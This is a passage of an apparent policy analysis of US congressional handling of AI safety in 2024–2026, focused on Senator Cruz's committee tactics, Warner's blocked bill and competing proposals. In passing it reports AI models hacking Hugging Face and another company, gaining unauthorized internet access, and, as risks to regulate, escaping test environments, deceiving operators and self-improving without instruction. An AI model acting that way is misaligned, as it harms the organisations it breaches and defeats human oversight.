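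Cruz did advance other AI bills that summer. On August 5 the committee approved four children's safety measures by voice vote, three of them specifically about AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Cruz wrote one of them, the CHATBOT Act, with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The Leadership Conference (2026), a civil rights coalition, called the markup "a missed opportunity" because it did nothing about bias and discrimination.

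The committee thus advanced protections for children but did not take up discrimination or catastrophe. This choice fits Cruz's arguments. He thinks identifiable victims, such as children harmed by chatbots, justify a new rule, while he has called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase and the existential dangers theoretical. A shortage of time alone would not explain this pattern. But children's safety is popular in both parties, and almost any chair might have put it first.

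### The July 2024 markup

Cruz had less control in July 2024, when he was ranking member and Cantwell's committee took up ten AI bills at once. Most passed by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The main exception was the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data, which passed 19–7.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, one of the two bills that mattered most for the dispute over safety, would have established the AI Safety Institute in law. The Biden administration had set up the institute on its own authority, so a later administration could close it just as easily. Under the bill, the institute would develop voluntary standards, and national laboratories would help test AI models. Cantwell's main partner on the bill was Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and other Republicans also sponsored it.

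The other was the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who later became majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It went further because some of its duties were mandatory. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that companies deploying "critical-impact" AI would have to perform detailed risk assessments, and that NIST would recommend safeguards for a wider group of "high-impact" systems. As introduced, the bill applied the critical-impact label to systems making significant decisions in areas such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice. It therefore dealt more with how people use AI than with what a frontier model might do on its own.

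Cruz told the committee that AI legislation should be "incremental and targeted". He had filed dozens of amendments, and an industry source told Axios (2024) that these could take up hours that other senators did not want to spend. One amendment would have replaced the whole institute bill with a ten-year moratorium on regulations drawn from President Biden's executive order or similar documents. A year later, Cruz proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The table shows the main amendments the committee considered, based on reports in Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) and Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024).

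| Cruz's amendment | Bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescind Biden's executive order on AI | Institute bill | Failed 14–12 on party lines |
| Require Congress to approve international agreements on AI | Institute bill | Failed; Young was the only Republican against |
| Remove environmental impact assessments | Institute bill | Failed |
| Bar agencies from promoting equity rules for AI ("no woke AI") | Institute bill | Passed |
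| Keep people linked to large technology companies out of AI policy work | Institute bill | Passed |
| Limit the bill to high-impact uses, such as critical infrastructure and national security | Thune–Klobuchar bill | Failed |

The two amendments that passed came from Cruz's complaints about censorship and about companies writing their own rules. The "no woke AI" amendment required the president to prohibit federal rules or guidance saying, for example, that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor, said it would destroy Cantwell's bill and gut Biden's order. He had a strong case on discrimination, but the amendment as reported did not remove the institute's authority to test whether models could help with weapons or hacking, so much of the bill would have survived.

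Democrats had the votes to defeat the amendment, as they showed on the executive order. IT Brew (2024) quotes a committee spokesperson's statement to FedScoop that Cantwell had accepted it to avoid giving Cruz a platform and delaying the committee, "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation". Cruz had bargaining power because he could delay the committee. A senator in the minority can win a concession this way, especially on the last day before a recess.

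His failed amendment to the Thune–Klobuchar bill would have kept the bill's duties for critical infrastructure and national security, which are closer to catastrophic risk than most of what it would have removed. This suggests that he didn't oppose every safety rule, and it fits his preference for light-touch regulation better than outright denial.

The opportunities to fix the bill never came. The committee did not formally report the institute bill to the full Senate until December 18, 2024, twenty weeks after the markup and sixteen days before the Congress ended, according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Chuck Schumer, one of the bill's sponsors, was majority leader and had more power than anyone else to bring it to the floor.

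In February 2026, Cantwell, Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced the bill (Senate Commerce Committee), and the Senate referred it to Cruz's committee (FastDemocracy, 2026). It was not on the agenda for the August 5 or September 16 markups. The September agenda did include bills on boxing, swimming pool safety and fisheries (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Such bills can take minutes, while a contested AI bill might take a whole morning, so the agenda doesn't prove that Cruz had time for one. It does show that he was willing to spend time on the JAWBONE Act, which was also contested.

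### The Judiciary subcommittee's hearings

The Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. Unlike the Commerce Committee in the same years, the panel made catastrophic risk a central subject. At the second hearing, it heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. The first hearing, with Sam Altman, and the last, with former insiders from AI companies, also covered severe risks. The others dealt with legislation, journalism and election deepfakes.

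Democrats controlled both committees, so party cannot explain the difference in their agendas. Jurisdiction explains some of it, since Commerce was also handling consumer privacy and the bills on NIST. But Blumenthal and Hawley were more interested in the warnings than the leaders of Commerce were. Their hearings suggest that a chair's interests matter a good deal for what a committee discusses, but are weaker evidence about what becomes law, because Congress never enacted the licensing plan the two senators proposed.

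Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how people talked about AI at these hearings, which had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped transcript passages of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos on the understandings of AI that the speakers seemed to share. This method, called thematic analysis, is good at finding recurring ideas but does not measure how often each one appeared. Leach presents representative quotations rather than counts.

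She found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits. Witnesses described what it might do one day, and senators often repeated this without the qualifications. Blumenthal, for instance, listed curing cancer among its uses.
- AI is inevitable. Both an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, compared it to a genie that nobody could put back in the bottle, and Blumenthal said that a pause was not going to happen.
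- American companies are building AI that carries American values. Leach calls this "AI nationalism" and connects it to warnings about China.

The last of these is close to Cruz's case for speed, but Leach's examples include Democrats such as Chris Coons of Delaware, who worried about AI that reinforces the Chinese system. Senators who wanted strict rules already believed in some version of the race with China, so Republican skeptics did not have to bring it into the debate.

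Zoe Lofgren has complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Leach agrees that the hearings neglected harms such as discrimination and environmental damage, but she mostly blames talk of future benefits, which can make any harm seem worth accepting. If she is right, excluding people who warn of extinction from the hearings would not have given present harms much more attention.

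Leach is less convincing about who took part. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and elsewhere that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. Her table lists 21 witnesses. It labels eight simply as industry, three as industry with a second label such as academia, and two as formerly industry. The industry's share was therefore anywhere from 38 percent to 62 percent, and the higher figure counts people like William Saunders, who left OpenAI and came to criticize it. Influence over senators' ideas is also hard to establish from transcripts, because a senator who echoes an executive may already have believed the same thing.

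### Who controls witnesses and questions

The majority party has much more control over who testifies than over what members ask. A chair decides the subject and invites most of the panel. By custom, the minority usually gets to choose a witness. The rules of both chambers also entitle it to at least one day of its own witnesses, but only once the majority has called a hearing. The political scientist Pamela Ban and her colleagues assembled data on hearings from 1960 to 2018 and found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders for information and which outsiders they ask.

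Questions are harder to control because members of both parties get a turn. For *C-QUERI* (2025), Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar collected transcripts of 16,130 hearings held between 2003 and 2022 and trained software to guess a questioner's party from the question alone. It was right 59 percent of the time, eight percentage points better than always guessing the more common party. Accuracy ranged from little better than chance in some committees to more than 70 percent in others, and it also depended on the type of hearing and whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

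An average of 59 percent means that many questions give little indication of the questioner's party. The figure also doesn't measure whether questions changed anyone's mind, and the data end before ChatGPT appeared. Still, the study suggests that a skeptical chair has limited power over what members ask once a hearing begins. The chair has a better chance of shaping the discussion by choosing the subject and the witnesses. At Cruz's hearing in May 2025, any Democrat could have asked about engineered pathogens, but the witnesses were four executives invited to discuss how America could win the AI race.

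### The request for hearings in the House

In the House, the main question in 2026 was whether to hold a hearing at all. On August 10, Greg Casar and 18 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and independent experts would also testify. They wrote in their letter, which Casar's office published, that Congress must act before an incident leads to "a much larger catastrophe".

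Two earlier critics of safety proposals, Ro Khanna and Valerie Foushee, signed the letter asking Congress to investigate. Khanna had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, and Foushee had signed the 2023 letter that questioned AI safety research. They were still concerned about present harms, since they also warned in the new letter that AI could displace millions of workers. Lofgren did not sign it, but members decline to sign letters for many reasons.

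Members of the minority cannot convene a hearing or compel anyone to testify (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Johnson's spokesman did not respond to a request for comment from MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Johnson had met Altman privately in June. He called that meeting very good and productive, and described a light-touch framework to prevent some of the technology's harms.

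Rep. Greg Casar sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate letters with a total of 23 numbered questions, and both companies answered in writing. On September 2, Casar's office (2026) published his assessment of OpenAI's reply, which he called "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. A committee with subpoena power could have required OpenAI to produce them.

Committee chairs can schedule hearings themselves, so the headline of Stanciuc's article slightly overstates Johnson's power by claiming that only he could arrange them. Jim Jordan had already used his position as a chair to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for internal records about censorship, and he could subpoena them if they refused. Casar, who wanted records of actual intrusions, could only request them.

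Three weeks after Casar's request, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee marked up 12 bills intended to strengthen American competitiveness and protect consumers, according to the committee's *Energy and Commerce Weekly Look Ahead* (2026). One was an Open-Source AI Leadership Act, listed in the committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). The House was still working on AI, but its Republican leaders were giving more time to competition than to the intrusions.

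On September 29 several of the executives were in Washington after all, having lunch at the White House with President Trump and Johnson. According to Roll Call, Johnson told reporters afterward that lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate". The statement came close to answering Casar but included no promise of a hearing.

Senators who don't chair committees have tried to get around the same obstacle. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A private briefing can inform senators, but nobody testifies under oath and the public doesn't hear it.

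### Rival explanations

The skeptics' views are one possible reason for these outcomes, and opposition from the White House is another. MeriTalk reported in August 2026 that Trump and his top aides had largely dismissed the potential for AI to do harm. Whatever they believed, Republican chairs had little to gain from a public hearing that contradicted the president two months before an election. This may explain Johnson's silence just as well as his own doubts do.

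White House opposition can't explain committee agendas in 2023 and 2024, when the White House wanted the AI Safety Institute to last. It also didn't stop every Republican chair in 2026. On September 30, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents and called for new regulation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this as putting him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Cruz could have held such a hearing too, though Hawley may have had less to lose because he has built much of his reputation on fighting technology companies.

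Industry lobbying is a plausible explanation for the moratorium on state laws, which large companies wanted. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* publicized support for Cruz's version from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, and the Club for Growth, which campaigns for low taxes and light regulation. But agreement doesn't show who persuaded whom. Lobbying is a much weaker explanation for Cruz's opposition to the institute bill, because OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill a few days before the July 2024 markup. Cruz cited their support as a reason for suspicion.

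Campaign money has grown since then. In August 2025, backers including Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Cruz had been making his arguments for two years by then. He had also just won a term that lasts until January 2031, so the fund could do little to him in 2026. Money is a more plausible influence on House members, who all faced election in November 2026. It might lead an undecided member to stay quiet about AI, but committee records would not show whether the member was avoiding the subject or simply not interested in it.

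Lack of time best explains what happened to the institute bill in 2024. The committee had pulled it from a planned markup in May, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), and did not vote on it until July 31, in an election year. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) immediately predicted that the ten bills were unlikely to pass in the time left. But the skeptics had some control over the calendar. Scheduling and policy conflicts had delayed the markup several times, and a ranking member with dozens of amendments can make a busy committee reluctant to start. Cruz probably affected the institute bill more by using up time than by changing its text.

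In 2026 the committee was also handling college sports, nominations and children's privacy. NAMIC (2026), a trade association for insurers, reported in July that such priorities could delay a children's privacy bill that Cruz, the chair, intended to mark up and expected to support. A bill he did not want therefore had little chance of advancing.

Democratic division over preemption made a broad AI law harder to pass. Republicans such as Cruz wanted any federal standard to limit state laws. Lori Trahan accepted a three-year preemption in her June 2026 draft with Jay Obernolte, while Doris Matsui and others had defended states' power to act. Trahan's later version let states set stronger rules, which left the two sides further from a bargain. This dispute explains well why no comprehensive bill could get 60 votes in the Senate, but it doesn't explain the lack of hearings well, since members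 can question Altman under oath without agreeing on what California may regulate. It also can't explain why the institute bill failed, because that bill was about voluntary standards.

### What a chair's views explain

The House Science Committee offers the most useful comparison with Cruz's committee in 2026. In June the Science Committee, under its Republican chair Brian Babin, approved a bill to establish in law a federal center to measure the risks of advanced AI. Cruz's committee had received the Cantwell–Young bill on similar matters four months earlier. Both committees had Republican majorities and dealt with the same White House, and the same companies lobbied them. The Trump administration had kept the center and its tests for weapons risks, so the bills did not obviously defy the president.

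The difference must therefore come from the committees themselves, and the chairs' priorities are a likely cause. Party may also have mattered, since chairs often favor bills from their own side. Obernolte, a Republican, was a lead sponsor of the House bill, while Cantwell, Cruz's chief opponent on the committee, led the Senate one. The Science Committee also had fewer subjects competing for its time. Even so, the comparison is better evidence of Cruz's influence than the lack of a Senate markup alone.

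His views explain even more clearly how he chose to use his time. He held two hearings and a markup on jawboning, and invited witnesses who shared his view of European regulation. His views also explain the equity amendment of 2024, which he won without being chair. They don't explain the lack of hearings on catastrophic risk before 2025, or Schumer's failure to bring the institute bill to a vote. The evidence is weaker for Johnson, because his views matched the president's wishes throughout.

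A chair's power is also mostly the power to block legislation. Cruz could keep a bill off his committee's schedule for months without persuading anyone, but he needed votes for the moratorium, which StateScoop said "lost virtually all support" before the Senate removed it. The CHATBOT Act got through committee easily because Democrats wanted it too.

In January 2027 Democrats will control the schedule, and Cruz could again try to slow a markup with amendments, as he did in 2024. Some Democrats are looking for a way to bypass the existing committees. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported in November that they were debating how to set guardrails quickly, and that one proposal was a new Senate AI committee. It could hold hearings that no current chair has wanted. Unless the Senate also let it write legislation, bills would still have to go through Commerce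 or another standing committee.

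## The Senate safety bill blocked in September 2026

In September 2026, many people were asking for a safety bill after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning of extinction. Senator Gallego's office cited Coxon in asking for a Senate committee devoted to AI (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But as the Senate began its last week before the midterms, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress could plausibly pass only a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs.

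### Warner's bill

On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent. He had first planned to ask on September 24, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). The bill was so new that it had no number.

The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security, as Roll Call reported.

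Forty-five days is enough time for some tests but not others. In the British AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, GPT-6 Astra typically took less than two days per run. But the trial in which novices attempted virus work with AI's help lasted eight weeks, so a board could not repeat it for each new model before that model's release date.

The access rule would also have done little about the worst incident of the summer, because an unreleased research model did most of the hacking at Hugging Face in July. The reporting rule might have helped more, because one of OpenAI's teams noticed unauthorized internet access in late May. If that had counted as an incident and started the 30-day reporting period, the board would have known by the end of June, before the agents broke into another company.

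Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that he hadn't talked to a member of either party who thought Congress could stand still. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor who had written a children's safety bill with Ted Cruz that summer, argued for mandatory standards. Less than two months before Anthropic went public, he asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

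### Cruz's objection

Cruz's objection alone stopped the bill. He said it would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This fits his long-standing worry about officials having leverage over AI companies.

The remark about judges could mean that the government would have to persuade a court before it stopped a release. Merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials examine the deal. To stop it, the officials generally have to go to court. Federal judges don't answer to the president, so an administration would find it harder to use safety rules against a company whose chatbot it disliked. But a judge can't test whether a model helps people make pathogens, so an agency would still have to do that and bring the evidence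 to court. Cruz's judges could therefore have worked alongside Warner's board, with the 45 days as the waiting period.

Cruz also said that federal standards must address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", which Warner's bill left in place. He again described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. His complaint about state laws is a reason to want a different bill, but not evidence that Warner's would fail to make AI safer. A senator who thought catastrophe was close might have accepted a bill without preemption to get a federal law sooner.

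Finally, Cruz said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He had a strong case, because passing the bill by unanimous consent would have created a new regulator without a hearing, a markup or a recorded vote. Many chairs would object to a bill that bypassed their committee. But Cruz could have given a safety bill a hearing at any time since January 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had gone to his committee exactly one year earlier, on September 29, 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Cruz was also negotiating a bill in private himself, and nobody had published its text.

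The objection is weak evidence of Cruz's personal influence, because any other senator could have made it. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had said two weeks earlier that he didn't see a solution developed enough to get a vote. Even if the bill had passed the Senate, it would have faced a House Speaker who was promising no legislation and a president who had called the issue a "hoax". So Cruz's objection probably did not keep the bill from becoming law. Because he objected, no other Republican needed to, so nobody knows how many would have.

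The next day, Cruz used the same tactic against a bill that was not about catastrophe. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he single-handedly blocked a bill by Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Deepfakes have the kind of identifiable victims that Cruz usually thinks justify a new rule.

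Warner promised to keep pushing his bill. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

### The talks with Thune and Klobuchar

While objecting, Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. That bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee that same month. Cruz's remarks were a change from July 2024, when he had called the existential dangers "all theoretical".

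On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the safety bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and had publicly voiced concerns about them.

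The negotiators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, Stan reported. If Cruz accepted those terms, he had no objection in principle to a powerful Commerce Department. But he may have disliked the department's proposed powers, or wanted judges to supervise them.

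The draft offered Democrats federal power over AI companies in exchange for giving up state laws. The value of that trade depended on how strict the federal rules would be. A duty to take reasonable precautions means little if the companies decide what is reasonable. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the companies would be left to decide this. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Democrats who expected to do well in the November elections also had little reason to accept terms in September that they might improve on in January.

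On the morning of Warner's request, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

Republicans held 15 of the committee's 28 seats, so Cruz could have got a bill through committee without any Democratic votes. But the bill would have needed 60 votes on the Senate floor, so he had a practical reason to insist on agreement. He had not insisted on it two weeks earlier, when he put the JAWBONE Act through committee although ten of the thirteen Democrats voted against it.

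The election did not visibly revive the talks. In early December, Hashim and colleagues compared the three strongest AI proposals, none of which came from Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar. Any bill still pending on January 3, 2027, expires with the old Congress. Thune will then lose control of the floor and Cruz will lose control of the committee, so they will have less to offer Democrats in return for preemption.

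### The White House accord

Later on September 29, the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by President Trump and the technology executives who had met with him that day. Roll Call quotes its central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which the accord follows with specific steps. Speaker Johnson said the industry's principles included "robust internal controls" and layers of internal and external review. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

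A company could take many of the same precautions under the voluntary accord as under Warner's bill, but Warner's board could have enforced its standards. A company that breaks its promise under the accord risks mainly its reputation and the president's displeasure. The accord also gave senators who preferred to wait a reason to do so, since the companies had just promised to act.

The signers made one concession, agreeing that Congress or regulators might sensibly make the steps binding "over time." Two weeks earlier, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Sponsors of a later bill can quote his agreement to him, though "over time" doesn't commit him to anything.

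### Republicans who wanted more

On the day of the objection, Hawley published an op-ed in the Washington Post calling for mandatory tests of frontier models before release, on national security grounds. His bill with Blumenthal would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program to test advanced AI, including for loss-of-control risk. According to Legisletter, the fine for not complying would be at least $1 million a day. A leading developer might be able to afford that minimum, which comes to $365 million a year, but the bill sets no low cap on the fine. Hawley described his aim more modestly to Roll Call, saying that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

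Thom Tillis rejected Trump's "hoax" label but wanted the industry to write the first rules. On September 29 he suggested a certification, perhaps like the international standards for quality management. Under such standards, an outside assessor checks whether a company follows a published procedure. That is stricter than self-policing, but a company can follow the procedure and still build something dangerous if the procedure doesn't test for the right things.

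Other Republicans worked with Democrats on narrower steps. Nathaniel Moran of Texas sponsored a bill with Ted Lieu that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Mike Rounds of South Dakota joined Cantwell in urging the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

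Some Republicans took the danger seriously, but they favored different remedies involving at least three departments, so no single bill had the support of all of them. The party was not trying to settle these differences either. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's announcement.

### The Obernolte and Trahan bill

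In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill in the House. It required less of developers than Warner's bill because it relied on published safety frameworks, which it paired with three years of preemption. According to Roll Call, Trahan wanted the Commerce Department, not the national security agencies, to do the federal work, and to do it in public view.

Critics said the draft conceded too much. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation. By September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, and Trahan said the bill should "just be the start".

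The June draft comes closer than Warner's bill to meeting Cruz's stated objections. It has a Republican sponsor, limits state laws and creates no board with power over releases. It still lacked enough support in September, which suggests that the skeptics' objections were only part of the problem. Democrats and safety groups also resisted a bill that gave Republicans much of what they had asked for, and Johnson, who controlled the House floor, did not bring it to a vote.

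### Cantwell's October framework

Cantwell set out her own framework on October 7, with six principles but no legislative text. She would have NIST write enforceable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the standards would have to cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; and agents that escape secure testing environments. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards.

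Testing would continue after the audit, shared between the government and outside groups. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that national security experts might test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better placed to check whether agents deceive their operators. Developers would also have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

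The bill goes well beyond the one Cantwell co-sponsored with Todd Young earlier in the year, which dealt with voluntary standards. It overlaps with Warner's bill but is broader. Cantwell included children's use of AI, worker training and the use of AI in consequential decisions, so Democrats did not have to choose between addressing catastrophic risk and addressing present harms.

The framework does not settle the penalties, which the aide said could be civil or criminal and would be negotiated later. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so Cruz could repeat his complaint about concentrated authority. He would have a harder time complaining of haste, because Cantwell published her principles months before she could move a bill. A bargain on state laws may be possible, since her stated objection is to preemption under a weak federal standard. She has not said how strong the standard would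 have to be for her to accept preemption.

### New committees and a House caucus

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader and made AI part of his campaign. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen would move bipartisan bills on safety, affordability and national security, set up a bipartisan joint committee with the House, and have existing committees oversee the AI industry. He also favored mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers.

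Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a Senate-only select committee. Gallego had asked for one in September, as had Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, who argued that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). According to Hickenlooper's office, his letter said the committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees". He also asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement altogether.

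The word "complement" in the proposals leaves the new committee's jurisdiction unclear. Commerce oversees NIST, Judiciary handles liability, and other committees cover the Energy Department's laboratories and military cybersecurity. A new committee that could write legislation would take work from all of them, and chairs seldom give up jurisdiction willingly. If it could only hold hearings, it would not threaten the existing committees' authority, but they could still decline to act on safety bills. Joint committees, including the one on economic policy, mostly study a subject and leave legislation to other committees.

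A select committee with real power could either hurt or help skeptics. It would prevent the chair of Commerce from keeping AI safety off the agenda. But if Republicans won back the Senate and put a skeptic in charge of the committee, that person would have more control over the subject than Cruz ever had.

Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads it with Moran and Don Beyer. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that the members cited the intrusion at Hugging Face and Anthropic's incidents. They plan to refine and endorse bills, and to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members after serious incidents.

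Greg Casar asked Johnson for something close to that last task in August and did not get it. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot subpoena a company's logs, mark up a bill or bring one to the floor. The seven Republicans in this caucus matter mainly because they show that some members of the party were willing to attach their names to the subject while Trump still opposed most regulation.

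### The proposals on the table in December

By early December, members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much else they would require, as Hashim and colleagues describe.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
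| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Schiff's bill comes closest to the licensing that Cruz has opposed since 2023. The SAFE AI Act would regulate the companies more closely, but most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends. The delay would give officials time to build better tests, which Zoe Lofgren thought were missing in 2024. But 18 months is a long time in AI development. The announcement that two models had solved the British institute's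 harder network came eight months after the first model finished the easier one.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Cruz had cited the lack of such a provision as one of his reasons for blocking Warner's bill, and the September draft from his own talks would have included preemption. On this issue, the skeptics were worse off at the end of the year than before he objected.

### What Cruz can still block

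Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again in January 2027, though the Senate will not formally fill the post until the new Congress meets. She chaired the committee until January 2025 and has been its ranking member since. Cruz, whose term runs until 2031, would normally succeed her as ranking member. He will not be able to keep a hearing off the calendar or leave a safety bill out of a markup, but he can still file dozens of amendments and use up the committee's time, which won him a concession in July 2024.

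On the floor he can refuse unanimous consent, as he did to Warner, and make the majority go through cloture. That would delay a bill by days, but he cannot defeat it alone. If Democrats hold 56 seats, Republicans will have 44, and sustaining a filibuster takes 41. Cruz's side could lose three Republicans but not four. Hawley already wants mandatory testing, and Thune and Young have sponsored milder bills, so a fourth defection is conceivable on a modest proposal but much less likely on one like Schiff's.

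The same arithmetic applies to any resolution creating a new AI committee if Republicans fight it. The need for a fourth Republican vote could also bring preemption back into the negotiations, because that senator may ask for it. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate alone.
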